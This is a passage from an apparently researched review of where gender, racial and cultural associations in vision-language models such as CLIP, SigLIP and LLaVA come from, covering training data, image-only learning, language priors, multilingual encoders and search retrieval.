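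The researchers then created three sets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample that kept the natural link between settings and topics. The second strengthened the link by drawing images from the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings. The third weakened it by making the topics for each combination more equally common. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), the link measured 0.255 in the natural set, 0.396 in the strengthened set and 0.166 in the weakened set.

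They trained models on each set with CLIP's loss and tested how much the type of camera affected the models' ability to match images by content. Given a photograph from a smartphone, for example, a model had to find a picture with the same content from a digital camera. The researchers compared its success when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the original photograph and when they came from the other type. A model unaffected by camera traces would do equally well in both cases.

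Models trained on the strong set were consistently more distracted than those trained on the natural set, and those trained on the weak set tended to be less distracted. The pattern held for three encoder designs. A second test measured how accurately the camera settings could be predicted from the embeddings, but its results were less conclusive.

This is a dose-response relationship, in which a stronger link in the training data produces a stronger effect in the model. It also shows that a model can learn a feature that captions don't mention. Few people write the aperture in their alt text, but the model can learn it because it is related to the topics of their captions. A model could likewise learn to use signs of race or class that captions never mention, provided those signs tend to appear with certain subjects.

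Stojnić and colleagues controlled the link more precisely in image classifiers trained on ImageNet categories rather than captions. They recompressed every picture with one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how often the setting matched the picture's category. As the link grew stronger, the models encoded more information about compression, and this information interfered more with object recognition. The models also became more sensitive to traces of resizing and of the camera's make, which the researchers had not linked to the categories. Training on one correlation can therefore affect how a model uses related features, which is how a proxy could preserve a social association.

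When the researchers assigned the JPEG settings entirely at random, the models' accuracy in identifying them fell almost to chance. No experiment on gender has removed an association so completely. Researchers can recompress a picture without changing what it shows, but a person's apparent gender is hard to separate from hair, clothing and setting, and they have to estimate it before they can balance it.

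## Could the associations come from images alone, the language model or later training?

Most of the gender association in WebLI-trained models remained after rebalancing, so it may have causes other than captions. CLIP learns only from image-text pairs, so the only other possible source is the images. A multimodal language model could also acquire associations from its earlier training on text and from post-training, which may shift them in different directions.

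### Associations without captions

If images alone are enough, a model trained without text should still show human-like associations. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2021) tested two such models, iGPT and SimCLR, both trained on ImageNet pictures without captions or category labels. iGPT learns by predicting a picture's pixels. SimCLR uses a contrastive loss, as CLIP does, but learns to match two altered versions of the same picture rather than a picture and its caption.

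Their version of the association test uses only pictures, so a set of pleasant pictures replaces the word "pleasant". The models reproduced eight biases that psychologists had documented in people, including a preference for flowers over insects and biases about race and gender.

SimCLR could learn such a link from cropping. One crop of a photograph may show mostly a woman and another mostly the kitchen behind her, and training makes the model's representations of the two crops more similar. Suppose 5% of all crops show a kitchen, but 10% do when the other crop from the same photograph shows a woman. By the same reasoning as for CLIP's loss, the ideal score for a woman and a kitchen would be ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than if the two were unrelated.

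Images reflect culture because people choose what to photograph and publish. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) cites an audit that found women more often in "home or hotel" scenes and men more often in "industrial and construction" scenes. Words also influenced which images the models were trained on, since ImageNet's creators found candidates by typing category names into search engines.

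These results weaken the claim that captions are necessary, but not the claim that associations come from the training data. Images are part of that data, so changing them should change what a model learns. A model trained only on images also cannot link people with words. It might represent pictures of Middle Eastern men as similar to pictures of weapons, but it would need some kind of text to link those men with the word "terrorist".

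### The same pictures can teach different associations

How a model learns from pictures affects which associations it forms. *A study on the distribution of social biases* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) compared 11 image-only models that shared one architecture and were all trained on ImageNet. Some were contrastive, like SimCLR. Others learned by sorting pictures into clusters or solving geometric puzzles, such as working out how far a picture had been rotated.

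The researchers ran 39 association tests on each model. At a significance level of 0.01, the contrastive models showed 8 to 12 biases, one of the clustering models showed two, and the rotation model showed none. The rotation result makes sense because a model can tell which way up a picture is without knowing who tends to appear where. However, the model that predicted the relative position of two image patches had one of the highest counts, perhaps because knowing which things appear together helps with that task. The overall difference between contrastive and other models was only just significant (p = 0.049).

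The tests also found biases in untrained networks with random weights. For 13 of these biases, Sirotkin and colleagues shuffled the pixels in the pictures of the groups or objects being compared, which left only the mix of colours and brightness. Eleven of the biases remained, probably because the pleasant pictures tend to be brighter than the unpleasant ones, and pictures of light skin are brighter than pictures of dark skin. Some of what these tests detect therefore comes from the test pictures themselves. Brightness is less likely to explain the differences between training methods, which appeared mainly in the deeper layers, where networks represent more than simple visual features.

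Brinkmann and colleagues tested six image-only models that use a newer architecture, the vision transformer. They also reported the direction of the biases, which a count does not show. In this selection from their 15 tests, a positive effect size *d* means that the model leans in the direction of the stereotype.

| Association tested | DINO | MoCo | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
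| Men with careers, women with family | 0.38 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Arab-Muslims less pleasant than other people | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Fat people less pleasant than thin people | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Native Americans less pleasant than European Americans | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −1.32 | −1.15 |
| Insects less pleasant than flowers | −0.12 | 1.68 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

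DINO and MAE learned from the same pictures, but their associations with Native Americans run in opposite directions. DINO learns to give similar embeddings to different views of a picture, while MAE learns to fill in hidden parts. So the data alone do not determine the direction of an association. But neither training method contains any information about Native Americans. A training method can only determine which patterns in the pictures a model uses, so it is unlikely to be a separate source of the associations.

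All six models leaned the same way on four of the 15 tests. If each model's direction were random, all six would agree on about one test in 32. Brinkmann and colleagues take this kind of agreement as a sign that the models learned those biases from their training data. But the models were all tested on the same pictures, which could also explain the agreement, and the researchers link some results about weight and skin tone to brightness.

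Across all 15 tests, 57 of the 90 results (63%) for the six image-only models lean in the stereotypical direction, compared with about 79% for the 131 CLIP models that Ghate and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests, but it would fit the idea that captions make a model's associations more like people's. Four of the image-only models did not even place flowers closer than insects to pleasant things.

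Brinkmann and colleagues also used an image generator to make 159,393 edited versions of ImageNet pictures with people's apparent gender reversed, then trained two models, MoCo and MAE, from scratch with these added. In MoCo, the link between men and careers fell 17%, from 1.25 to 1.04. In MAE it rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.55, but the edited pictures also lowered MAE's accuracy on a standard recognition test from 82.9% to 71.2%. The MoCo result suggests that pictures alone can give a model a gender association and that changing them can weaken it, although the additions covered only a small part of the dataset.

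### Training on the same pictures with and without captions

Comparing CLIP with an image-only model is usually a poor test of what captions contribute, because CLIP has trained on far more images. Two studies from 2025 removed that difference. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same 10 million web images, for the same number of passes. Only CLIP received the captions. The two models recognised ImageNet objects almost equally well (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO).

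Captions did change what the model learned to distinguish. CLIP was much better than DINO at telling apart car models, with 74.7% accuracy compared with 54.1%, and somewhat better at telling apart bird species. Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures that one model rated as very similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to group pictures by the kind of object or visible text, and DINO by colour and style.

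In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using MetaCLIP's web data and image-only models of up to 7 billion parameters. At that size, image-only training matched CLIP on a wide range of tests, including questions about pictures.

Both studies measured ability, and their main results do not include social associations. However, a direct test could use their pairs of models, which differ only in whether they received captions. If the image-only model linked women with home scenes as strongly as the model trained with captions did, captions could not have added much to that link. The test would have to control for brightness, because a model that groups pictures by colour is more likely to produce the false associations that appeared in random networks.

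Liu and colleagues' results suggest one way captions could contribute to the associations. Captions that name car models train the encoder to detect small differences between cars. Captions that name occupations or nationalities could likewise train it to detect features that distinguish groups of people, and the effect could appear even in a test that uses no words.

### Answers that come from text

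A multimodal language model can answer a question about a picture partly from what it learned by reading. For a question *q* and an image *v*, Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

$$\frac{P(\text{he}\mid q,v)}{P(\text{she}\mid q,v)}=\frac{P(\text{he}\mid q)}{P(\text{she}\mid q)}\times\frac{P(v\mid \text{he},q)}{P(v\mid \text{she},q)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the language prior, the odds the model would give without the picture. The second is the evidence in the picture. Suppose a model has learned from text that a mechanic is nine times as likely to be "he" as "she". If a blurry picture favours a woman by 4 to 1, an ideal model would still give "he" a probability of 69%. If a clear picture favours a woman by 100 to 1, the probability of "he" falls to 8%.

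If an association comes from the language model, it should appear even when the question is asked without a picture, be strongest when the picture is unclear, and remain after the image encoder is changed. It should also depend on the language of the text. These predictions differ from those for associations learned from captions.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, examined how reliance on text develops during training. They tracked two quantities while tuning LLaVA-1.5 on instructions. One is how much more probable the sample answers became when the model had both the image and the question, and the other is how much more probable they became with the question alone:

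$$G_{\text{image}}=\log P_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid q,v)-\log P_{\text{start}}(a\mid q,v)$$

$$G_{\text{text}}=\log P_{\text{tuned}}(a\mid q)-\log P_{\text{start}}(a\mid q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *v* the image and *a* the sample answer. "Start" is the model before tuning, and "tuned" is the same model later in tuning. The two quantities rose almost together, which Chen and Li interpret as strong evidence that the improvement came from text.

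The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The difference between the two quantities is the change in how much the picture adds to an answer's probability. If both rise equally, the picture adds as much as it did before. Much of the shared improvement could come from learning the style of the sample answers, which helps with or without the picture.

Preference training gives clearer evidence. The gain for preferred answers was larger with text alone than with the picture, so the picture's contribution shrank. When Chen and Li penalized the text-only gain, the model also invented fewer details, and the rate of such errors fell by 27% on one test.

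Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, studied the same problem in trained models. They gave each model a picture and a sentence with a missing word. In one example, the missing word is the game that some women are playing on the beach. "Volleyball" is a likely guess from the text alone, but the picture shows the women playing soccer and the men playing volleyball.

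The researchers split the task into four stages and asked whether the model could do each one: find the right object or activity in the picture, connect it with the right people, reject the misleading alternative, and complete the sentence. They then took the cases where the guess from text alone was wrong and compared those where the model kept that guess with those where the picture led it to the right word.

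| Stage | Kept the wrong guess | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right object or activity | 64–93% | 78–99% |
| Connected it with the right people | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Rejected the misleading alternative | 16–30% | 53–61% |

The ranges cover four models. In most failures, the models recognised what was in the picture but also accepted a false description of it. For example, they recognised the soccer but also agreed that the women were playing volleyball.

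Fang and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered all the earlier questions correctly but still completed the sentence wrongly. Accuracy in this last stage was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when the text very strongly favoured a wrong word. Some of these comparisons had only about 50 examples in one group, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Rewording a sentence so that it favoured the wrong word less strongly sometimes changed the answer, but the researchers selected these examples to show that this can happen, so they don't indicate how often it does.

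Neither study tested associations with social groups. A comparable social test would show a model a picture of a female surgeon and a male nurse and ask who is operating. The results make it plausible that a model could recognise both people and still choose the wrong one because of its training on text.

### Where the association sits

Researchers have also tried to find the part of a model that holds an association. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies causal mediation analysis to GLIP, a model that finds objects in pictures when given a list of their names. GLIP has an image encoder, a text encoder and layers that combine the two. Causal mediation analysis separates the direct effect of a change from the effect that passes through some intermediate part.

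Weng and colleagues measured how often GLIP reported an object that was not in the picture, and compared pictures of men with pictures of women:

$$\text{Bias}=\sum_{\text{object}}\bigl|\text{FPR}(\text{object},\text{men})-\text{FPR}(\text{object},\text{women})\bigr|$$

FPR is the false positive rate. GLIP tended to falsely detect furniture and pets around women, and vehicles around men. The score for photographs from COCO was 1.434.

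The researchers then removed signs of gender from one input at a time. Blacking out the people lowered the score by 33%, and replacing "man" or "woman" in the text with "person" lowered it by 15%. In a smaller collection, the reductions were 13% and 6%. Applying the change only inside the image encoder produced about 53% of the effect of blacking out the people. Changing both inputs lowered the score more than changing either one alone, but by less than the two separate reductions added together, so the biases in the two parts mostly overlapped.

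Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute more than twice as much as text, but the two changes were not equally strong. Blacking out a person also removes clothes, posture and anything in the person's hands. GLIP's text was little more than a list of objects, with few words about gender to replace. Two thirds of the COCO score remained with the people blacked out, which suggests that much of it came from differences in where men and women were photographed. Some of the score is also noise, since even two random halves of the men's pictures differed by 0.278.

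A later study, *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found the largest effects in the language layers. The researchers asked eight multimodal language models questions such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" and then swapped "male" and "female". One layer at a time, they replaced the model's internal activity with a mixture that included its activity under the original question, and measured how much of the difference between the two answers passed through that layer.

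In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the effect on one set of photographs, and the vision layers for 34% to 35% each. In the smaller InstructBLIP model, the last language layer accounted for 50% and the vision layers for almost nothing. The language layer's larger share is unsurprising in both models, because the experiment changed a word in the question but not the picture. The figures for LLaVA's vision layers are harder to explain, because its image encoder never receives the question and the changed word should not affect those layers' activity.

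Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their measure identifies good places to reduce bias, by weakening six layers in turn. The layers' measured effects correlated only weakly (0.33) with the changes in bias score. Weakening the layer with the second-largest effect hardly changed the score, while weakening vision layers with small effects changed it a lot, possibly because the model could no longer process the image well and answered "no" by default. In InstructBLIP, even the relative effects of the vision and language layers reversed when the question did not mention an occupation.

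One study mainly changed the picture and the other changed the question, and each found the largest effect on the side, image or language, that it had changed most. Their findings about the source of gender bias therefore do not contradict each other.

Finding an association in one part of a model also does not show where the association came from. CLIP's image and text networks both learn from captions, so an association learned from captions can end up in the vision layers of LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder. But PaLI's image encoder stayed fixed during the main phase of training, so anything the model learned from captions in that phase could only be stored in its language component. Identifying the source of an association therefore requires changing the training.

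### Female associations that disappear before the answer

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) is the most detailed study of where social associations are located. The study used an image generator to make 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing people whose faces were missing or hidden, and a human reviewer removed any picture with visible signs of gender. When asked what the person in the picture was doing, three of the four multimodal language models almost never mentioned gender. When told to guess the gender, all four mostly answered "male".

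| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

To examine the models' internal representations, Marin-Llobet and colleagues took the visual tokens at each layer and found the 20 closest words in a list of male and female terms. If 14 are female and six are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4 in the female direction. For firefighters, the tokens leaned male throughout the network. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean collapsed in the last ones.

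Two interventions suggest that the middle layers influence the answer. Removing a "gender direction" from the visual tokens at one middle layer of Qwen2-VL reduced "female" answers for nurses from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations for which the model's usual answer was "male". A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

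Simple co-occurrence does not easily explain the male answers, since most hairdressers are women and LAION-400M shows only slightly more men than women. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare the answers with the human habit of treating a generic person as male. The training data could still be responsible. For example, 92% of the hairdressers in training pictures might be women, with some visible sign of gender, such as long hair, on 95% of the women but only 40% of the men. Pictures without any sign would then show women and men about equally often (4.6% and 4.8% of all hairdresser pictures). A model that learned this would treat a missing sign as evidence for a man.

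The researchers looked for the source of the associations in three ways. First, they changed the colour of one piece of clothing. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue scrubs. The models had therefore learned to associate pink with women. They could have learned this from captions or from pictures of women wearing pink.

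Second, they gave Qwen2-VL the names of occupations without a picture. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female signal grew in the last layers instead of collapsing. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the language model's text prior alone produces the male answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further and conclude that the associations originate in the image encoder. However, the collapse happens after the visual tokens have entered the language model, whose layers may treat them differently from words. The test therefore does not rule out the language model as a cause.

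### What later training changes

In their third comparison, Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested whether post-training creates the associations. If it does, a model's base version, before instruction tuning, should not have them. They ran the same internal test on the base and tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, with 25 pictures per occupation. The base version already leaned female for nurses and florists and male for firefighters and construction workers. The female signal fell in the last layers of both versions, but it fell more in the tuned one. Post-training seems to have strengthened this pattern rather than created it.

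The comparison covers only gender and occupation in one fairly small model, and it provides no direct evidence about race, crime or beauty. It also measured only internal signals, so it does not show whether the base version would have guessed "male" as often, or whether post-training, as the researchers assume, taught the models to leave gender out of their descriptions. Finding the pattern in the base version also does not show whether text or captioned images produced it, because that version had already been trained on both.

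Outside researchers usually can't access a base version of commercial models such as GPT and Gemini. They have to infer the effects of post-training from patterns in the models' answers, such as the unusually small gender gap in the attractiveness ratings that Grandas and colleagues collected.

Post-training could also strengthen a stereotype without any examples about social groups. If preference training makes a model rely more on text and less on the picture, as Chen and Li found in LLaVA, what the language model had already learned about mechanics and nurses will influence its answers more.

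## Do captions from other languages and places produce other associations?

Comparing languages is another way to find out where a model's associations come from. If models learn a community's associations from its captions, then models trained on two communities' captions should differ where the communities differ and agree where they agree. Both parts of this prediction need testing, since two models could differ only because one had less training data, or agree only because researchers tested them on the same photographs.

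The theory of contrastive training makes the prediction more exact. Suppose women appear in 20% of the pictures captioned "engineer" in one language and 40% in another, but in 85% of the pictures captioned "nurse" in both. If women make up the same share of all pictures in the two languages, the gap between an ideal encoder's scores for women and men on "engineer" should differ between the two models by

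$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}-\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx 0.98$$

The gap for "nurse" should not differ. First impressions of faces are less useful for this kind of test because average ratings from different world regions are so similar.

Most research on culture in vision-language models has measured knowledge of objects and places, such as whether a model can recognise youtiao (Chinese fried dough) or guess which country a kitchen is in. A model can have this knowledge without sharing the culture's evaluative associations, which link a person or thing with a judgement such as "trustworthy" or "frightening".

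### One picture, several languages

In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) compared captions that speakers of seven languages wrote for the same pictures. They first translated the captions into English to remove differences in grammar while keeping those in content. On average, captions in any two languages shared 63.1% of their objects and 39.5% of the relations between objects. Sets of captions in three languages named 46% more objects than sets in a single language.

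Some of this variation is probably personal rather than cultural. The captions came from Crossmodal-3600, a collection of 3,600 pictures captioned in 36 languages. Berger and Ponti (2024) point out in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* that it had only two writers per language. The collection also has only about two captions per picture in each language, so the three-language sets may have named more objects partly because they contained more captions.

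Ye and colleagues' training experiment is more relevant to whether models pick up these differences from their training data. They gave separate copies of a captioning model called GIT extra training on the same 1,800 pictures. Each copy received captions from a different language, all translated into English. On new pictures, each copy matched the captions from its own language better than the other copies did. For captions translated from Japanese, the copy trained on Japanese captions scored 0.27 on a measure of shared content, compared with 0.23 for the copy trained on English ones. Those captions came from a Google captioning service, but captions written by people gave the same pattern. Because the pictures were identical, the captions must have caused the differences. The copies learned which details to mention, but the experiment did not test how they judged people.

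Berger and Ponti extended the comparison to 31 languages and found that speakers largely agree on whether to mention people. When a picture showed a person, about 66% of captions mentioned the person. The largest differences between languages were in mentions of the background, especially the sky. Languages from neighbouring places tended to mention similar things, though the correlation was weak (0.34).

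Speakers of different languages differ in how they describe people, though they also share some habits. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, a 2017 study, found that Dutch, German and American writers all mentioned ethnicity mainly for people who were not white. The study also cites two datasets from Asia. In one, English-speaking writers called a woman in a photograph "Asian", while Chinese writers called her "middle-aged". In the other, Japanese writers used "foreign" and "overseas" so often for the mostly Western photographs that the researchers changed the instructions to prevent it.

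Models trained on English captions learn little about white faces from the word "white", probably because writers seldom use it. Given the habits described above, models trained on Dutch or German captions should have the same weakness, and a model trained on Chinese captions should instead have trouble with the Chinese word for "Asian". None of the studies described here tested this.

### English-only and global training data

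*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) estimates that only a third of the image-text pairs in a random web crawl are in English. Yet many influential models, including the original CLIP, learned mostly or entirely from English pairs, which favours Western people and places. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of this choice. They trained three SigLIP models on each of three versions of the WebLI dataset, using ten billion examples per model. The first version contained only English pairs, and the second contained pairs in all languages. The third contained the same global pairs with every caption translated into English, so that the model would not have to learn other languages.

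| Test | English pairs only | Global pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Country where a photograph was taken | 23.2% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

For example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. Its accuracy at recognising household objects was also 32.5 percentage points lower for the lowest income group than for the highest. Training on global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points.

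The largest improvement was in guessing the country, a test that uses only the image encoder. Pouget and colleagues gave a simple classifier the embeddings of up to 25 example photographs from each country. The global models had therefore learned to represent visual differences between countries. Captions may have helped, but the global data also contain more photographs from those countries, and the experiment changed the pictures and captions together.

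All of these tests measure knowledge. Pouget and colleagues say that their subject differs from social stereotypes, and they did not examine how the two are related. A model could get better at recognising Iranian landmarks while its link between Middle Eastern men and the word "terrorist" stayed the same or grew stronger.

### A hundred billion pairs

In the Google study *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) measured both cultural knowledge and stereotypes in the same models. They trained SigLIP models on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion different image-text pairs. Each model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the smaller datasets were repeated during training.

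Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-caption pairs did not significantly change results on standard Western benchmarks (p = 0.9) but improved them on cultural ones (p = 0.002). The cultural tests again covered household objects, landmarks and guessing where a photograph was taken. One model's accuracy at guessing where photographs of household objects were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

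Gender stereotypes did not weaken with ten times as much data. Given an unrelated picture, the models chose the label "male" over "female" about 85% of the time with either amount of data. Wang and colleagues also had the largest model choose between two occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager", for photographs of men and women. The extra data did not reduce the gender differences in its choices.

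Data transmission predicts both results. The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest one, so "nurse" should accompany women at about the same rate in each. An ideal encoder's association depends on that rate, not on the number of examples, and ten billion pairs already include plenty of nurses. More examples can still help with rare knowledge. Telugu pages, for instance, make up 0.036% of the data, or about 3.6 million pairs in the 10-billion set and 36 million in the full one.

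Wang and colleagues' study is a better test of dataset size than the comparisons between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, because those two datasets also differ in how they were filtered. But its three datasets all had the same mix of cultures, so the study could not show whether a different mix would produce different stereotypes.

### The language model as a second route

A multimodal language model can also acquire a cultural viewpoint from text. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built versions of LLaVA on two language models from 2023. Llama 2 was trained on mostly English text, and Baichuan 2 on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. Both had 7 billion parameters and were trained on the same amount of text. The researchers used the same CLIP image encoder and the same training pictures for both versions.

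They measure Western bias by dividing the model's score on Western examples by its score on East Asian ones, so 1 means equal performance. Two of the tasks, naming household objects and answering questions about pictures, mainly measure knowledge. In the third, the model identifies the emotion an artwork evokes, and the correct answer is the one most English-speaking or most Chinese-speaking annotators gave. This task comes closer than any other in these image studies to testing a predicted difference in evaluation, particularly for the artworks that one group found pleasant and the other unpleasant.

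| Artworks and language of the question | Llama 2 | Baichuan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All artworks, in English | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| All artworks, in Chinese | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Groups disagreed, in English | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| Groups disagreed, in Chinese | 2.47 | 1.23 |

The model trained on more Chinese performed more evenly across the two viewpoints, even when the questions were in English. On picture questions asked in Chinese, the ratio fell from 1.50 to 1.17. But the comparison covers only two language models, which also differ in other ways that may have affected the results. A ratio can also fall because a model gets worse at the Western half of the test.

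Ananthram and colleagues also varied the language of the image captions. Adding Chinese captions did not consistently reduce Western bias, and for Baichuan 2 it raised the ratio for English questions about all the artworks from 1.98 to 3.40. This is weak evidence that captions don't convey cultural associations, because the Chinese captions were machine-translated from English and so described what English speakers had chosen to mention. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) makes the same criticism of translated training data, and notes that some German speakers see "Heuriger benches" where English speakers see tables.

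Ye and colleagues provide more evidence that text matters. LLaVA's image training used English data, but its captions still differed by language. When the researchers had it caption pictures in five languages, sets of captions in three languages named about 24% more objects than sets in a single language. The image encoder worked the same way whatever the language, so the differences must have arisen in the language model. They may partly reflect uneven fluency rather than culture.

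### Do shared encoders spread English associations?

Many multilingual encoders use the same text network for every language. An association learned from English captions could therefore affect searches in Turkish or Swahili, even if no one ever wrote it in those languages.

For some models, this is almost guaranteed by the training method. M-CLIP keeps CLIP's image encoder and adds a text encoder *f* that learns to place a translated caption where CLIP's own text encoder *e* placed the English original. Its training minimises

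$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert f(t_{\text{translation}})-e(t_{\text{English}})\bigr\rVert^2$$

If the training succeeded perfectly, every translation would match every picture exactly as well as the English caption does, and CLIP's associations would appear in every language. Any difference between languages would then be an error rather than a sign of local culture.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested four multilingual encoders (M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP, CAPIVARA-CLIP and SigLIP 2) in ten languages. They conclude that every model has a stronger gender skew than its English-only baseline. They also conclude that the shared encoders of NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP 2 carry English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender, and that SigLIP 2 amplifies English crime associations in Xhosa, which has few captions.

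The figures in the paper's first version, which covered the other three models, do not clearly support these conclusions. According to the text, NLLB-CLIP's gender skew for crime labels in English was 2.58, eleven times that of a CLIP baseline. But the detailed results list 2.58 as the skew for race and 0.07, below the baseline, as the skew for gender. The text also gives an average gender skew of 3.11 for this model in Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, but the detailed figures for those languages range from 0.03 to 0.59.

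Even if the figures were consistent, the test could not identify where a stereotype came from. The skew does not show which group has the higher rate, so a model could link crime with men in English and with women in Turkish and receive the same score in both. To show that a stereotype had spread from English, researchers would at least have to find the same groups linked with the same words in both languages.

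Grammar can distort the scores too. In the Spanish test captions, "a dishonest person" is "una persona deshonesta", where the adjective has a feminine ending, while the adjective in "una persona fiable" (a trustworthy person) has the same form for both genders. If the encoder places captions with feminine endings closer to pictures of women, it will seem to associate women with dishonesty. This might help explain why Al Sahili and colleagues report stronger biases in languages with grammatical gender.

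The models' training data limit the test further. M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP learned their new languages from machine-translated captions, so they had little chance to learn what Turkish or Xhosa speakers write about pictures. CAPIVARA-CLIP started from a version of OpenCLIP already trained on web captions in many languages, but its extra training used machine-translated captions, so its scores could reflect either set of captions, or both. SigLIP 2 also trained on captions from non-English pages, but these made up only a tenth of its data, and Tschannen and colleagues also filtered the data to reduce bias.

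Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, provide clearer evidence that different languages share a route from words to pictures. They studied SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, another multilingual encoder. MetaCLIP 2 matched pictures with Swahili captions correctly 22.1% of the time. The researchers then took the internal vector that summarises the caption so far and, shortly before the end of the text network, replaced it with the vector from the English version of the same caption. Accuracy rose to 69.1%, about the same as for English. Using the vector from an unrelated English caption instead made accuracy worse than with no replacement.

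The last layers can therefore use a summary from English even when the rest of the caption is in Swahili. An association held in those layers, or in the image encoder, could affect both languages. But the experiment measured retrieval, not stereotypes. The low starting accuracy also suggests a problem for audits, because an unusual score for some group may be only an error if the model can barely process Swahili captions.

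### Stereotypes that differ between languages

Findings from text-only models are closer to the prediction. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, a review by Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), concludes that multilingual models have the same social biases as models that process English. Newer work finds that the biases also vary between languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same model produced different rates of stereotypes in English and Swahili. The two languages differed most on culturally specific topics and least on topics that people discuss everywhere, roughly as expected if the models had learned from each community's text. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) likewise describes earlier research as showing variation between languages but no common pattern.

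None of the image studies made an equivalent comparison for stereotypes about people. That would require a measure of what each community associates with a group, a count of how its captions describe that group, and models trained on captions its members wrote. Websites in different languages also publish different photographs, so researchers would need to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the captions, for example by having each community describe the other's images.

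## How do learned associations reach a model's judgements?

An association affects people only when a model's output depends on it. The output may be a ranked list of photographs, a generated picture or a sentence about someone. Models produce each kind of output through different steps, and an association can weaken, strengthen or disappear during those steps.

### From embeddings to search results

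A search engine built on a contrastive encoder stores an embedding for every picture. When a user types a query, the text network turns it into an embedding, and the program shows the pictures whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it first. The ranking uses the embeddings without further training, so this is the most direct way for learned associations to affect a model's judgements.

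*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared models' associations with their search results in two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP and in BLIP-2, a later model that can also match images with text. One experiment used 6,000 portraits, 1,000 for each combination of two genders and three races (Asian, Black and white). For each portrait, the researchers calculated an effect size *d* with a single-item version of the association test, using the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant of about 20,000 words that people had rated.

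The researchers then had the model retrieve the 500 words closest to each portrait and averaged the human ratings of those words. Within each group, they correlated this average with *d* across the 1,000 portraits. Other experiments used words or group names to retrieve pictures. The mean correlation over 114 analyses was 0.83.

The researchers classify 42 of the 114 analyses as baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four kinds of experiment that combine a social group with pleasantness average about 0.82, so the checks do not inflate the overall figure.

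Both measures come from the same embeddings, however, which could make a high correlation almost inevitable. Suppose the cosine between portrait *i* and word *w* has this form:

$$\cos(v_i,t_w)=a_w+\beta_i\,p_w+\varepsilon_{iw}$$

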